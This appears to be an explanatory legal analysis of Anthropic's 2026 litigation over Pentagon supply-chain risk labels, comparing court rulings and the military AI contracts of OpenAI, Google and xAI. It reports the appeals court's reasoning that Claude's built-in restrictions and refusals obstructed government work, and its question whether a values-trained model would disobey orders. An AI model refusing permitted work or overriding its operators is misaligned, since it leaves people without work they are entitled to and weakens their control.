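A supplier challenging a Section 4713 decision must file directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of receiving notice, and no other court may review the decision. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 label in a federal trial court, together with Trump's ban on federal agencies using its technology and Hegseth's order to military contractors. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

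The two laws look alike, but they differ in ways that could decide a case.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | Surveil, deny, disrupt or degrade the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or manipulate the product or the information on it |
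| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and a chance to respond in advance, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| How far exclusion reaches | Pentagon purchases for national security systems | An agency's information technology contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

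Congress wrote Section 3252 in 2010, when it worried that a global supply chain had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". When Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018, it described the source of the threat as "any person", which covers an American company much more easily. But that phrase identifies only who can pose the risk, and the agency must still fear that the person will do one of the things listed in the law.

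Both laws also require the agency head to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

### Lin's injunction in March

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which preserves the status quo until the court reaches a final decision. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, described a public debate over whether the Pentagon or a private company should decide what military AI can safely do. She found that Anthropic would probably win on its free speech, due process and statutory claims. She called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Chambers' *The Department’s War with Anthropic*, a lawyers' summary of the ruling.

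The accompanying *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California barred the agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" the measures "in any manner". Lin delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from her court, for emergency relief. The government appealed on April 2 but never asked for an emergency stay.

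The injunction left the Section 4713 label alone, because Lin had no power to review it.

### The August judgment

Both sides agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, without a trial, according to Roger Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal publication Lawfare.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its statements, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the statements were a substantial reason for the response. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found all three. Lin relied heavily on the government's stated reasons. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memorandum treated the company's hostility in the press as raising the risk. Lin also thought that announcing the punishment on social media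 before starting the formal process made little sense unless Hegseth wanted to make an example of the company.

The government usually has more freedom to react to speech by its own contractors, much as an employer does with staff. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply because Trump and Hegseth had done far more than end a contract. Lin also held that Anthropic would win even if it did apply. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

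Anthropic's due process claim was based on the Fifth Amendment, which generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to object before it takes away a legal right. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, damage to a company's reputation triggers this requirement only if the company also loses a legal status, and Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin found no emergency that justified skipping the notice. She thought notice would have helped, because the Pentagon's main fear rested on a misunderstanding about access to Claude that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

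Lin held that Section 3252 is about "covert acts or hacks", not a supplier's public position on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Michael said his office had taken over AI risk assessments in a reorganization, but Lin found no sign that anyone had changed the regulation.

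She also found the decision arbitrary, mainly because the reasons seemed to come after it. The government argued that an official may prefer a result before the formal process begins, and cited a Supreme Court case that allowed this. But the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering, whereas Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic was the easiest part to judge legally, because the government conceded that no statute allowed it. The government argued that nobody should have taken the order literally, but several law firms had already told clients that contractors might do best to reconsider their ties with Anthropic.

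Anthropic did not win everything:

- Lin rejected its claim that Trump's ban violated the separation of powers. Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution.
- She rejected one statutory claim against the departments of Health and Human Services, Commerce and Veterans Affairs, the Securities and Exchange Commission and NASA, because the record did not show that they had made final decisions to drop Claude.
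- She ruled for four bodies, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, that had played no part in the ban.

Anthropic got the relief it wanted, a permanent injunction and vacatur, which cancels the Section 3252 label (Gellis and Masnick, 2026, *supply chain risk*). Lin explained that vacatur alone would not stop agencies from carrying out Trump's ban. MeriTalk reported that she refused the government's request for a seven-day pause because the government had been under the March injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

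### The D.C. Circuit's two rulings

Anthropic first asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 label while the case went on, and the court refused on April 8. The three judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and did not answer them. They compared the harm on each side and thought Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm," while a suspension would interfere with military purchasing during a war.

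Amodei had publicly said that the label would not affect most customers and had told employees that Claude had reached number two in the app store. The judges cited both statements against Anthropic's claim of harm. They still accepted that the company could suffer serious, unrecoverable losses, so they expedited the case. They also asked how Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery, which became an important issue.

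On June 3 the Pentagon reconsidered the label and kept it. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second, "protective" petition against that decision. The court combined the two petitions.

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic. Their signers included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

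The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under Section 4713. The court gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped government users from getting work done, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Katsas also quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer might reasonably wonder whether a model trained this way would follow an order that conflicted with those values.

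The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. On the speech claim, it held that Anthropic had failed to show causation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the law professor Eugene Volokh, writing in Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorize the action, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the definition of a supply-chain risk. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since finding that Anthropic met the definition would have supported the majority. Henderson's approach makes the Pentagon's motive irrelevant, because Hegseth could have acted sincerely and still used a power that Congress had not given him.

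### The same facts, read two ways

The courts had somewhat different evidence, because the government told the Washington court more about how Anthropic could influence Claude. They also reviewed different actions, because only Lin could consider Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Even so, they interpreted many of the same events.

| Fact | Lin | The D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
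| Amodei's public refusal on February 26 | Protected criticism that provoked a punishment | Final rejection of an essential contract term |
| Hegseth's post on February 27 | Direct evidence of retaliation | Strong language about a business dispute |
| Claude's refusals of government requests | A problem with a commercial model, with no sign of malice | Evidence that built-in restrictions can obstruct government work |
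| The question about a military operation | One executive's question, which led to no action | A dispute that left the Pentagon unsure how Claude would perform |
| Notice after the decision | Too late, because there was no emergency | Prompt enough, with a fair chance to respond |

The majority's account of the military operation is the hardest of these to accept. Michael and Amodei had both accepted the use, so little was left to dispute. An executive's question could still have made officials nervous, but it is weak evidence about how the software would behave.

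### What caused the designation?

Both courts used nearly the same test for retaliation. They agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the government did so because of the advocacy.

Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had kept giving it work. Amodei's long essay in January did not end the talks, and the Pentagon acted only after he rejected its terms. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige the department to continue a relationship it considered dangerous.

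Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without causing trouble, and that nobody at the Pentagon had called the company untrustworthy until the argument became public. The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its criticism, because Amodei's February 26 statement contained both.

Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier is more revealing and supports Katsas's position, because the threat depended on the contract term, not on whether the company kept quiet.

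Lin went too far in concluding that the government had conceded that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic. The government's lawyers wrote that the company could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, but they were describing a risk, and Hegseth had plainly offered to drop the threat in exchange for a signature. Lin's reading of "strong-arm" as public pressure is also doubtful, because Trump had complained that Anthropic was trying to force the Pentagon to "obey their Terms of Service".

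Other evidence supports Lin's view. A customer that can't agree on terms normally just stops buying. A refused contract term does not explain why a security assessment included complaints about Anthropic's publicity, why Trump ordered the housing finance regulator to drop Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

The finding of retaliation is therefore strongest for the two February orders and weakest for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own work, which was the only action before the D.C. Circuit. Both courts could be mostly right about what they reviewed, but they can't easily both be right about the two formal labels, because Hegseth issued both on the same day, largely on the basis of Michael's memorandum.

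### Can an openly stated limit be sabotage?

If the refusal caused the label, the government still has to explain why a refusal is a security risk. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier to reduce such a risk, but it does not mention suppliers who reject contract terms.

Suppose a company sells the Army a mapping program and says openly that the program will not cover a certain country. The gap could be disastrous in a war, and the Army would have good reason to buy a different program. But the company has not sabotaged its maps, because the Army knows which country is missing.

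Anthropic's two restrictions fit this example well because they were promises about how Claude would be used and did not change how it worked. Lin's position was well supported under Section 3252, which requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system.

Section 4713 is more difficult because "otherwise manipulate" can mean either to interfere with something dishonestly or simply to control it. The majority evidently read the phrase broadly. Anthropic says in its rehearing petition that the ruling applies "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

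The broad reading of "manipulate" would make every software supplier a potential supply-chain risk, because every software company controls the design of its product and changes how it functions with each new version. The words around "manipulate" also suggest a narrower reading, since sabotage and malicious functions are the work of enemies and criminals.

The government has a narrower, stronger argument. If Anthropic secretly altered the next version of Claude, as the government's lawyers said they feared, that would be manipulation on almost any reading of the statute. The statute covers a "risk" that someone "may" do this, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic planned to.

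But a finding of risk needs some evidence, and the Pentagon had found no tampering. Under this argument, the company's candor counts against it, because officials learned about its views from the company itself.

The other limits in Section 4713 could narrow the effect of the broad reading. An agency must find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would work. But these limits help only if judges check those findings carefully, and the majority stressed that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job.

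Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own discussions pointed to a different kind of threat. The criticism is fair, but the government has a good reply. Congress had the word "adversary" available from 2010 and chose "any person" instead in 2018.

### Was the notice good enough?

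Section 4713 normally requires an agency to hear from the supplier before deciding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic learned of Hegseth's decision only afterward, by email. According to Morse, the majority accepted that urgent national security grounds justified skipping that step.

The Pentagon had a plausible case for acting quickly, since it was at war and could sensibly stop adding Claude to new systems at once while gradually removing existing copies. But it gave itself 180 days for the removal, and hearing from Anthropic first might have taken a week or two.

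Another recent case makes the majority's position harder to defend. On August 18 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin's order describes it, the court held that the government must normally show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before applying the label, unless there is a particular need for speed. The next day Anthropic sent the judges a letter about a new legal authority, probably this ruling.

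Winning the notice argument might not help Anthropic much. In Hesai's case, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without canceling it. The Pentagon has already reconsidered Anthropic's label once and kept it. To remove the label permanently, the company probably has to win on the meaning of the statute or on retaliation.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing by the full court, known as "en banc". Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the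 company warned the government could punish other American businesses for refusing Pentagon demands.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision "troubling" and says it increases uncertainty for contractors. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so its reaction is no surprise, but the concern is reasonable because a contractor can't easily tell which disagreements with the Pentagon might now count as a security risk.

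According to the petition, the ruling also conflicts with Lin's. This is one of the petition's weaker points, because a trial court's decision about a different statute does not bind an appeals court. A conflict with the Hesai ruling would be more serious, if the full court saw one, because judges dislike having two rules for similar cases.

Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, and points to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it declines. Rehearings are rare, and some judges who dislike the majority's reasoning may hesitate to overrule the Pentagon on wartime purchasing. But the panel split over the meaning of a law that few courts have interpreted, which is a good reason for more judges to look at it.

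The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. The court had not ruled by November 20, when Morse was still predicting its decision.

The government's Ninth Circuit appeal of the March injunction is also unresolved. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's final judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would need to challenge that judgment to undo her ruling. There seem to be no public reports of a Ninth Circuit decision. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agreed with Lin about retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stood, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to step in.

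### What Anthropic can sell now

In practice, Anthropic cannot sell to the Pentagon but can sell to almost everyone else. MeriTalk described a similar result in April, after the first pair of conflicting rulings.

| Customer | Can it use Claude? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | No, under the Section 4713 label |
| A military contractor, in its work for the Pentagon | No, under the same label |
| The same contractor, in other work | Yes |
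| A civilian federal agency | Yes, if it chooses to |
| A company with no military business | Yes |

Section 4713 permits an agency to exclude a supplier but does not require it, so Hegseth could withdraw the label and sign a contract with Anthropic whenever the two sides agreed on terms.

The right to work with contractors outside the Pentagon is worth a lot to a company that sells widely. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of bans would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Before her injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

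Anthropic could still lose access to civilian agencies. Lin's judgment stops the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's ban, but it does not require them to buy Claude. The heads of other agencies can also use Section 4713. If one of them issued a label, Anthropic would have to challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, where the September ruling is now the precedent.

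## What terms did OpenAI, Google and xAI accept?

All three companies accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused, and agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI and Google also got some wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though most of it depends on existing law or the Pentagon's judgment. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, but the public knows Google's and xAI's terms only through officials and press reports.

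| Company | Classified agreement | Permitted use | Known wording on surveillance and weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February 23, 2026 | "All lawful use" | None |
| OpenAI | February 27, amended March 2 | "All lawful purposes" | Limits on both, mostly tied to law and policy |
| Google | April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | A statement that the model "should not" serve either purpose without appropriate oversight |

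### xAI signed first

xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" by mid-February, while OpenAI and Google were only showing some flexibility. By February 23, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, xAI had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model on those systems.

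xAI may have obtained more than a bare any-lawful-use clause. Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, wrote on X that both xAI and OpenAI had accepted contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms. He called this the "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. But without xAI's contract, it is impossible to tell what its safety mechanisms are, or whether they resemble OpenAI's.

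### How OpenAI reached its agreement

On February 23, a source told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal", although the Pentagon had sped up the talks in case it lost Claude. Before OpenAI reached a deal on February 27, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to keep its models in the cloud and have researchers with security clearances track their use. Axios thought the Pentagon might object to these conditions as it had to Anthropic's, but the agreement OpenAI announced included both.

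Altman later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). OpenAI explained that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab and said Anthropic should not be labeled a supply-chain risk.

OpenAI published excerpts from the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's restrictions, but the contract wording meant to protect them is much weaker.

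### What the clauses allow

On weapons, the Pentagon agreed that OpenAI's system would not control autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause bans only what another rule already bans. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that choose human targets themselves. If they approved such a weapon, OpenAI's clause would probably not stop the Pentagon from running it on OpenAI's model, whereas Anthropic's restriction would stop the Pentagon from running it on Anthropic's.

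The original surveillance clause had the same weakness. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of legal authorities. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. A search that followed Pentagon procedures would arguably be constrained, no matter how many people it covered. The clause also did not mention purchased data, a legal gap that Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out to Fortune (2026).

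On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added language that addressed this problem directly. The system must not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon said it understands this to prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring them, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is an improvement because Pentagon lawyers could no longer easily argue that a search was acceptable just because someone had bought the data legally. The new ban also covers surveillance of a single person, whereas Anthropic's covers only mass surveillance.

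The added language still leaves gaps. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, thinks leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. She also thinks the word "intentionally" might "swallow the prohibition", since the Pentagon could treat information about Americans as a by-product of some other task. If the Pentagon ran a whole city's phone locations through the model to find one foreign agent, the model would process the movements of perhaps a million Americans, but the Pentagon could say it was intentionally tracking only the foreigner.

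That difference might explain why the Pentagon accepted this wording days after, by Amodei's account, it asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". A ban on deliberately tracking Americans might still allow the search for the foreign agent, which a ban on bulk analysis would stop. The public reaction to OpenAI's deal may also have made the Pentagon more flexible.

The table compares OpenAI's published terms with Anthropic's two restrictions, as Anthropic and the California court describe them.

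| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI, after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Bans mass surveillance, even if lawful | Bans intentional surveillance at any scale, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | Sought to limit bulk analysis | Bans using it for deliberate tracking or monitoring |
| Autonomous weapons | Bans lethal autonomous warfare | Bans independently directing the weapons where law or policy requires human control |
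| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate restriction in dispute | Bans automating those that already require a person's approval |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | May use Claude | Need a new agreement |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract and a safety system that OpenAI runs |

OpenAI said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services under this contract. That exclusion could matter more than any of the wording about surveillance, because it is easy to apply without deciding what counts as surveillance. But OpenAI did not include it in the contract language it quoted, so it may be only an assurance.

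### Does repeating the law add a limit?

A contract clause that forbids only what the law already forbids can still give the supplier a remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but if the violation also breached its contract, OpenAI could complain on its own behalf and perhaps terminate the agreement. Tillipman makes this argument in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

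If the government broke the terms, any remedy would probably come late. Under a traditional federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterward. Prototype agreements like Anthropic's fall outside that system, so the supplier has whatever dispute procedure it negotiated. OpenAI has not disclosed which kind of contract it signed. It says it could terminate the contract over a breach, but by then the surveillance or the attack would already have happened. The Pentagon might also resist a termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement.

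A contract could also add a limit by holding the government to today's rules even if those rules change. OpenAI says its contract does this, because it refers to surveillance and weapons policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the contract's sentence about Directive 3000.09 only describes current policy and that what counts as a "lawful purpose" changes with the law.

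The published text mostly supports the skeptics. It gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, only in a sentence about testing, and the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years given for the surveillance laws don't help much, because they are the years Congress passed them, and Congress has amended the 1978 act since. A clause saying "as in effect on February 27, 2026" would have settled the matter, and the unpublished part of the contract may contain one.

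This became a practical question in June, when Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive. OpenAI's position is that a looser directive would not loosen its contract, but if its critics are right, Hegseth can relax the contract's weapons clause by changing the directive, without asking OpenAI.

### OpenAI's control over its own system

OpenAI's better protection may be technical. It says it will run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around a model), and send engineers with security clearances to work with the government. The safety stack includes classifiers that the company can update and use to check whether the Pentagon is respecting OpenAI's red lines. Anthropic had nothing comparable on classified networks.

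If the system works as OpenAI describes, it could stop a banned use before it happens. It could also detect a pattern across thousands of requests, which is how mass surveillance would probably appear. The Pentagon had objected to a supplier's "veto power", but Tillipman (2026) suggests that OpenAI's system might constrain the department more than Anthropic's two restrictions would have.

But in his January strategy, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models free of policy constraints that may limit lawful operations. If OpenAI's filter blocks something lawful, the published excerpts don't establish whether the company's discretion overrides the Pentagon's right to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack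 annoys them". He expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, so OpenAI's control depends partly on having a better product.

Cloud-only deployment is also a weaker barrier to autonomous weapons than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on an "edge" device, such as the drone itself. That is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon with a reliable connection could receive targets from a model in a distant data center. OpenAI would then be relying on its filters and staff to notice that use.

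### Amodei's memo and OpenAI's defense

Amodei attacked OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in an internal memo of about 1,600 words, sent to more than 2,000 employees. He called the agreement "80% safety theater", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. TechRadar reported that he accused OpenAI of caring more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse, and questioned its acceptance of "all lawful use". Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew a backlash from people who had broadly sympathized with Anthropic.

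The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memo to February 27, so Amodei was criticizing the agreement as it stood before the March amendment. He had a good case against that wording, because neither main clause clearly banned anything lawful. He was less fair about the technical safeguards. OpenAI argued that other labs had reduced their models' guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies, which reasonably describes Claude Gov. Anthropic had stronger promises than OpenAI but almost no way to check whether they were kept, while OpenAI said it could monitor use.

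OpenAI was too confident in claiming that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, "including Anthropic's". Its announcement included no test results for the classifiers and did not explain what would happen if the Pentagon demanded changes to them. On surveillance, OpenAI relied partly on the Pentagon's assurance that mass domestic surveillance was illegal and that the Pentagon had no plans to conduct it. The Pentagon had told Anthropic much the same, but Anthropic had wanted a firmer commitment.

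### Google's terms

Google signed its deal with the Pentagon on April 27, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The company confirmed that it had amended its existing Pentagon contract to provide API access, which lets the department's software send requests to Google's models. The Information, which first reported the terms, said the full details were classified.

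That reporting made one clause public. As quoted by The Jerusalem Post, Google and the Pentagon agree that the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and that it "should not" be used for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause mentions "target selection", so on paper it covers more than Anthropic's weapons restriction, which lets Claude propose targets to an officer.

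Google's clause is probably the weakest of the known limits in practice. It uses "should not", which in a contract normally expresses a recommendation, rather than "shall not", which would impose a duty. The condition about oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, which would permit mass surveillance as long as someone suitable supervised it. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that Google also has no veto over what the government does with the model. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the clause "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

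Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This could be innocent, since a filter designed for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with an army engineer. But OpenAI says it kept full discretion over the same kind of safeguard. Michael had wanted every supplier on "the same exact terms", but evidently didn't get them, at least in April.

### The agreements of May 1

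On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Breaking Defense reported that the first version listed seven companies and that Oracle joined later that day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and covers networks at Impact Level 6, where Claude had been running, and Level 7.

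These companies do not all sell the same thing, so a clause about what a model may do would mean something different for each of them. Amazon had already supplied the cloud computing for Claude, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Reflection had not publicly released a model by early July, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat (Warren, 2026).

Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She requested the full text by July 20. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording it had denied Anthropic. The last answer would be a good test of Lewin's claim that Anthropic had turned down the same compromise.

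The Pentagon said the new agreements would prevent it from depending on one vendor. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

### How employees responded

Employees at OpenAI and Google began objecting before either company had signed with the Pentagon. On February 26, the day Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, they published an open letter supporting him, which hundreds eventually signed. They warned that the Pentagon was trying to get their employers "to agree to what Anthropic has refused", according to Fortune (2026). Employees of both companies later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

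The protest probably helped change OpenAI's contract. Tillipman attributes the March 2 amendment to public backlash, including the letter and a user boycott that helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles "as clear as possible". But it had called its protections strong on February 28 and was rewriting them two days later, which is hard to explain without the backlash.

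More than 560 Google employees published a letter on April 27 urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google signed the deal that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's source. In 2018 a staff revolt led Google to give up Project Maven, its earlier Pentagon contract, but this time its leaders "dug in", Fortune (2026) reported.

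In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. But two months later it sold the Pentagon a general-purpose model on terms that gave Google no veto over how the military would use it.

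## Can an AI company limit how a military uses its models?

An AI company can refuse to supply a military on terms it dislikes, but it has little power over what the military then does with other companies' AI. Reuters described the January talks as an early test of whether Silicon Valley could influence how the military uses AI. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. By May, Anthropic's main rivals had agreed to let the department use their models for any lawful purpose. The refusal affected the wording of OpenAI's contract and probably helped interest Congress in the issue, but there is no evidence that it stopped the military from doing anything.

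### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to military intelligence, at first mainly to identify objects in drone video. Google was one of the contractors. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and that June the company announced it would not renew the contract, which was reportedly worth only about $9 million. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

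Google's employees got what they wanted, but Palantir took over the work on Maven. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion through 2029.

Google's promise did not last either. The company removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, and in 2026 it signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon over the objections of more than 560 employees. Staff protests work by making a contract more trouble for managers than it is worth. That is easier with a $9 million contract than with a place on the military's main AI networks. Even when a protest succeeds, managers can reverse their decision once the protesters have left or lost interest.

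Maven later became the main way the military used Claude. The Washington Post reported that the system, then running on Claude, suggested and ranked targets during the war with Iran, and that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has since moved Maven to other models. Maven has now continued after losing two suppliers in disputes over military use of their technology.

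The government reacted very differently to Google in 2018. It let the company withdraw without declaring it a security risk or telling other contractors to avoid it, so Google's experience was a poor guide to the consequences Anthropic would face for refusing.

### Contracts and the cost of switching

A contract limits a customer only if the customer keeps its word or the supplier can detect violations. Anthropic could not have detected violations by the Pentagon, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". As far as anyone knows, the Pentagon did respect the policy. But an existing contract does not help the supplier when the customer wants new terms for the next deployment, as the Pentagon did with GenAI.mil. The customer then needs some other reason to accept the supplier's limits.

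Anthropic's best leverage was that Claude was hard to replace. A customer that needs months to switch will often accept terms it dislikes, and in February Claude was the only model running on the Pentagon's classified systems. This dependence gave Anthropic some time, but it also made the restrictions look more dangerous to officials, who hurried to sign other suppliers. In a June White House memorandum, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors".

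The advantage lasted about seven months, from the ban in February to the removal deadline at the end of September. A company can probably use it only once, because the customer will then pay for a second supplier, even an inferior one, to avoid being in the same position again.

### Did a better model give Anthropic more power?

A supplier also controls access to its next model. This matters only if the new model is much better than what the customer already has. Mythos, which Anthropic announced on April 7, seems to have been such a model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software, at no charge to national security customers.

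Amodei discussed possible joint work on Mythos with senior White House officials on April 17, seven weeks after Trump wrote of Anthropic that the government would "not do business with them again". The order calls the talks "productive and constructive". News reports cited in the order said that the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules to let agencies use the model, and that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

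Lin had blocked the ban in March, so the civilian agencies were not defying Trump. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence explaining why it would collaborate on such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

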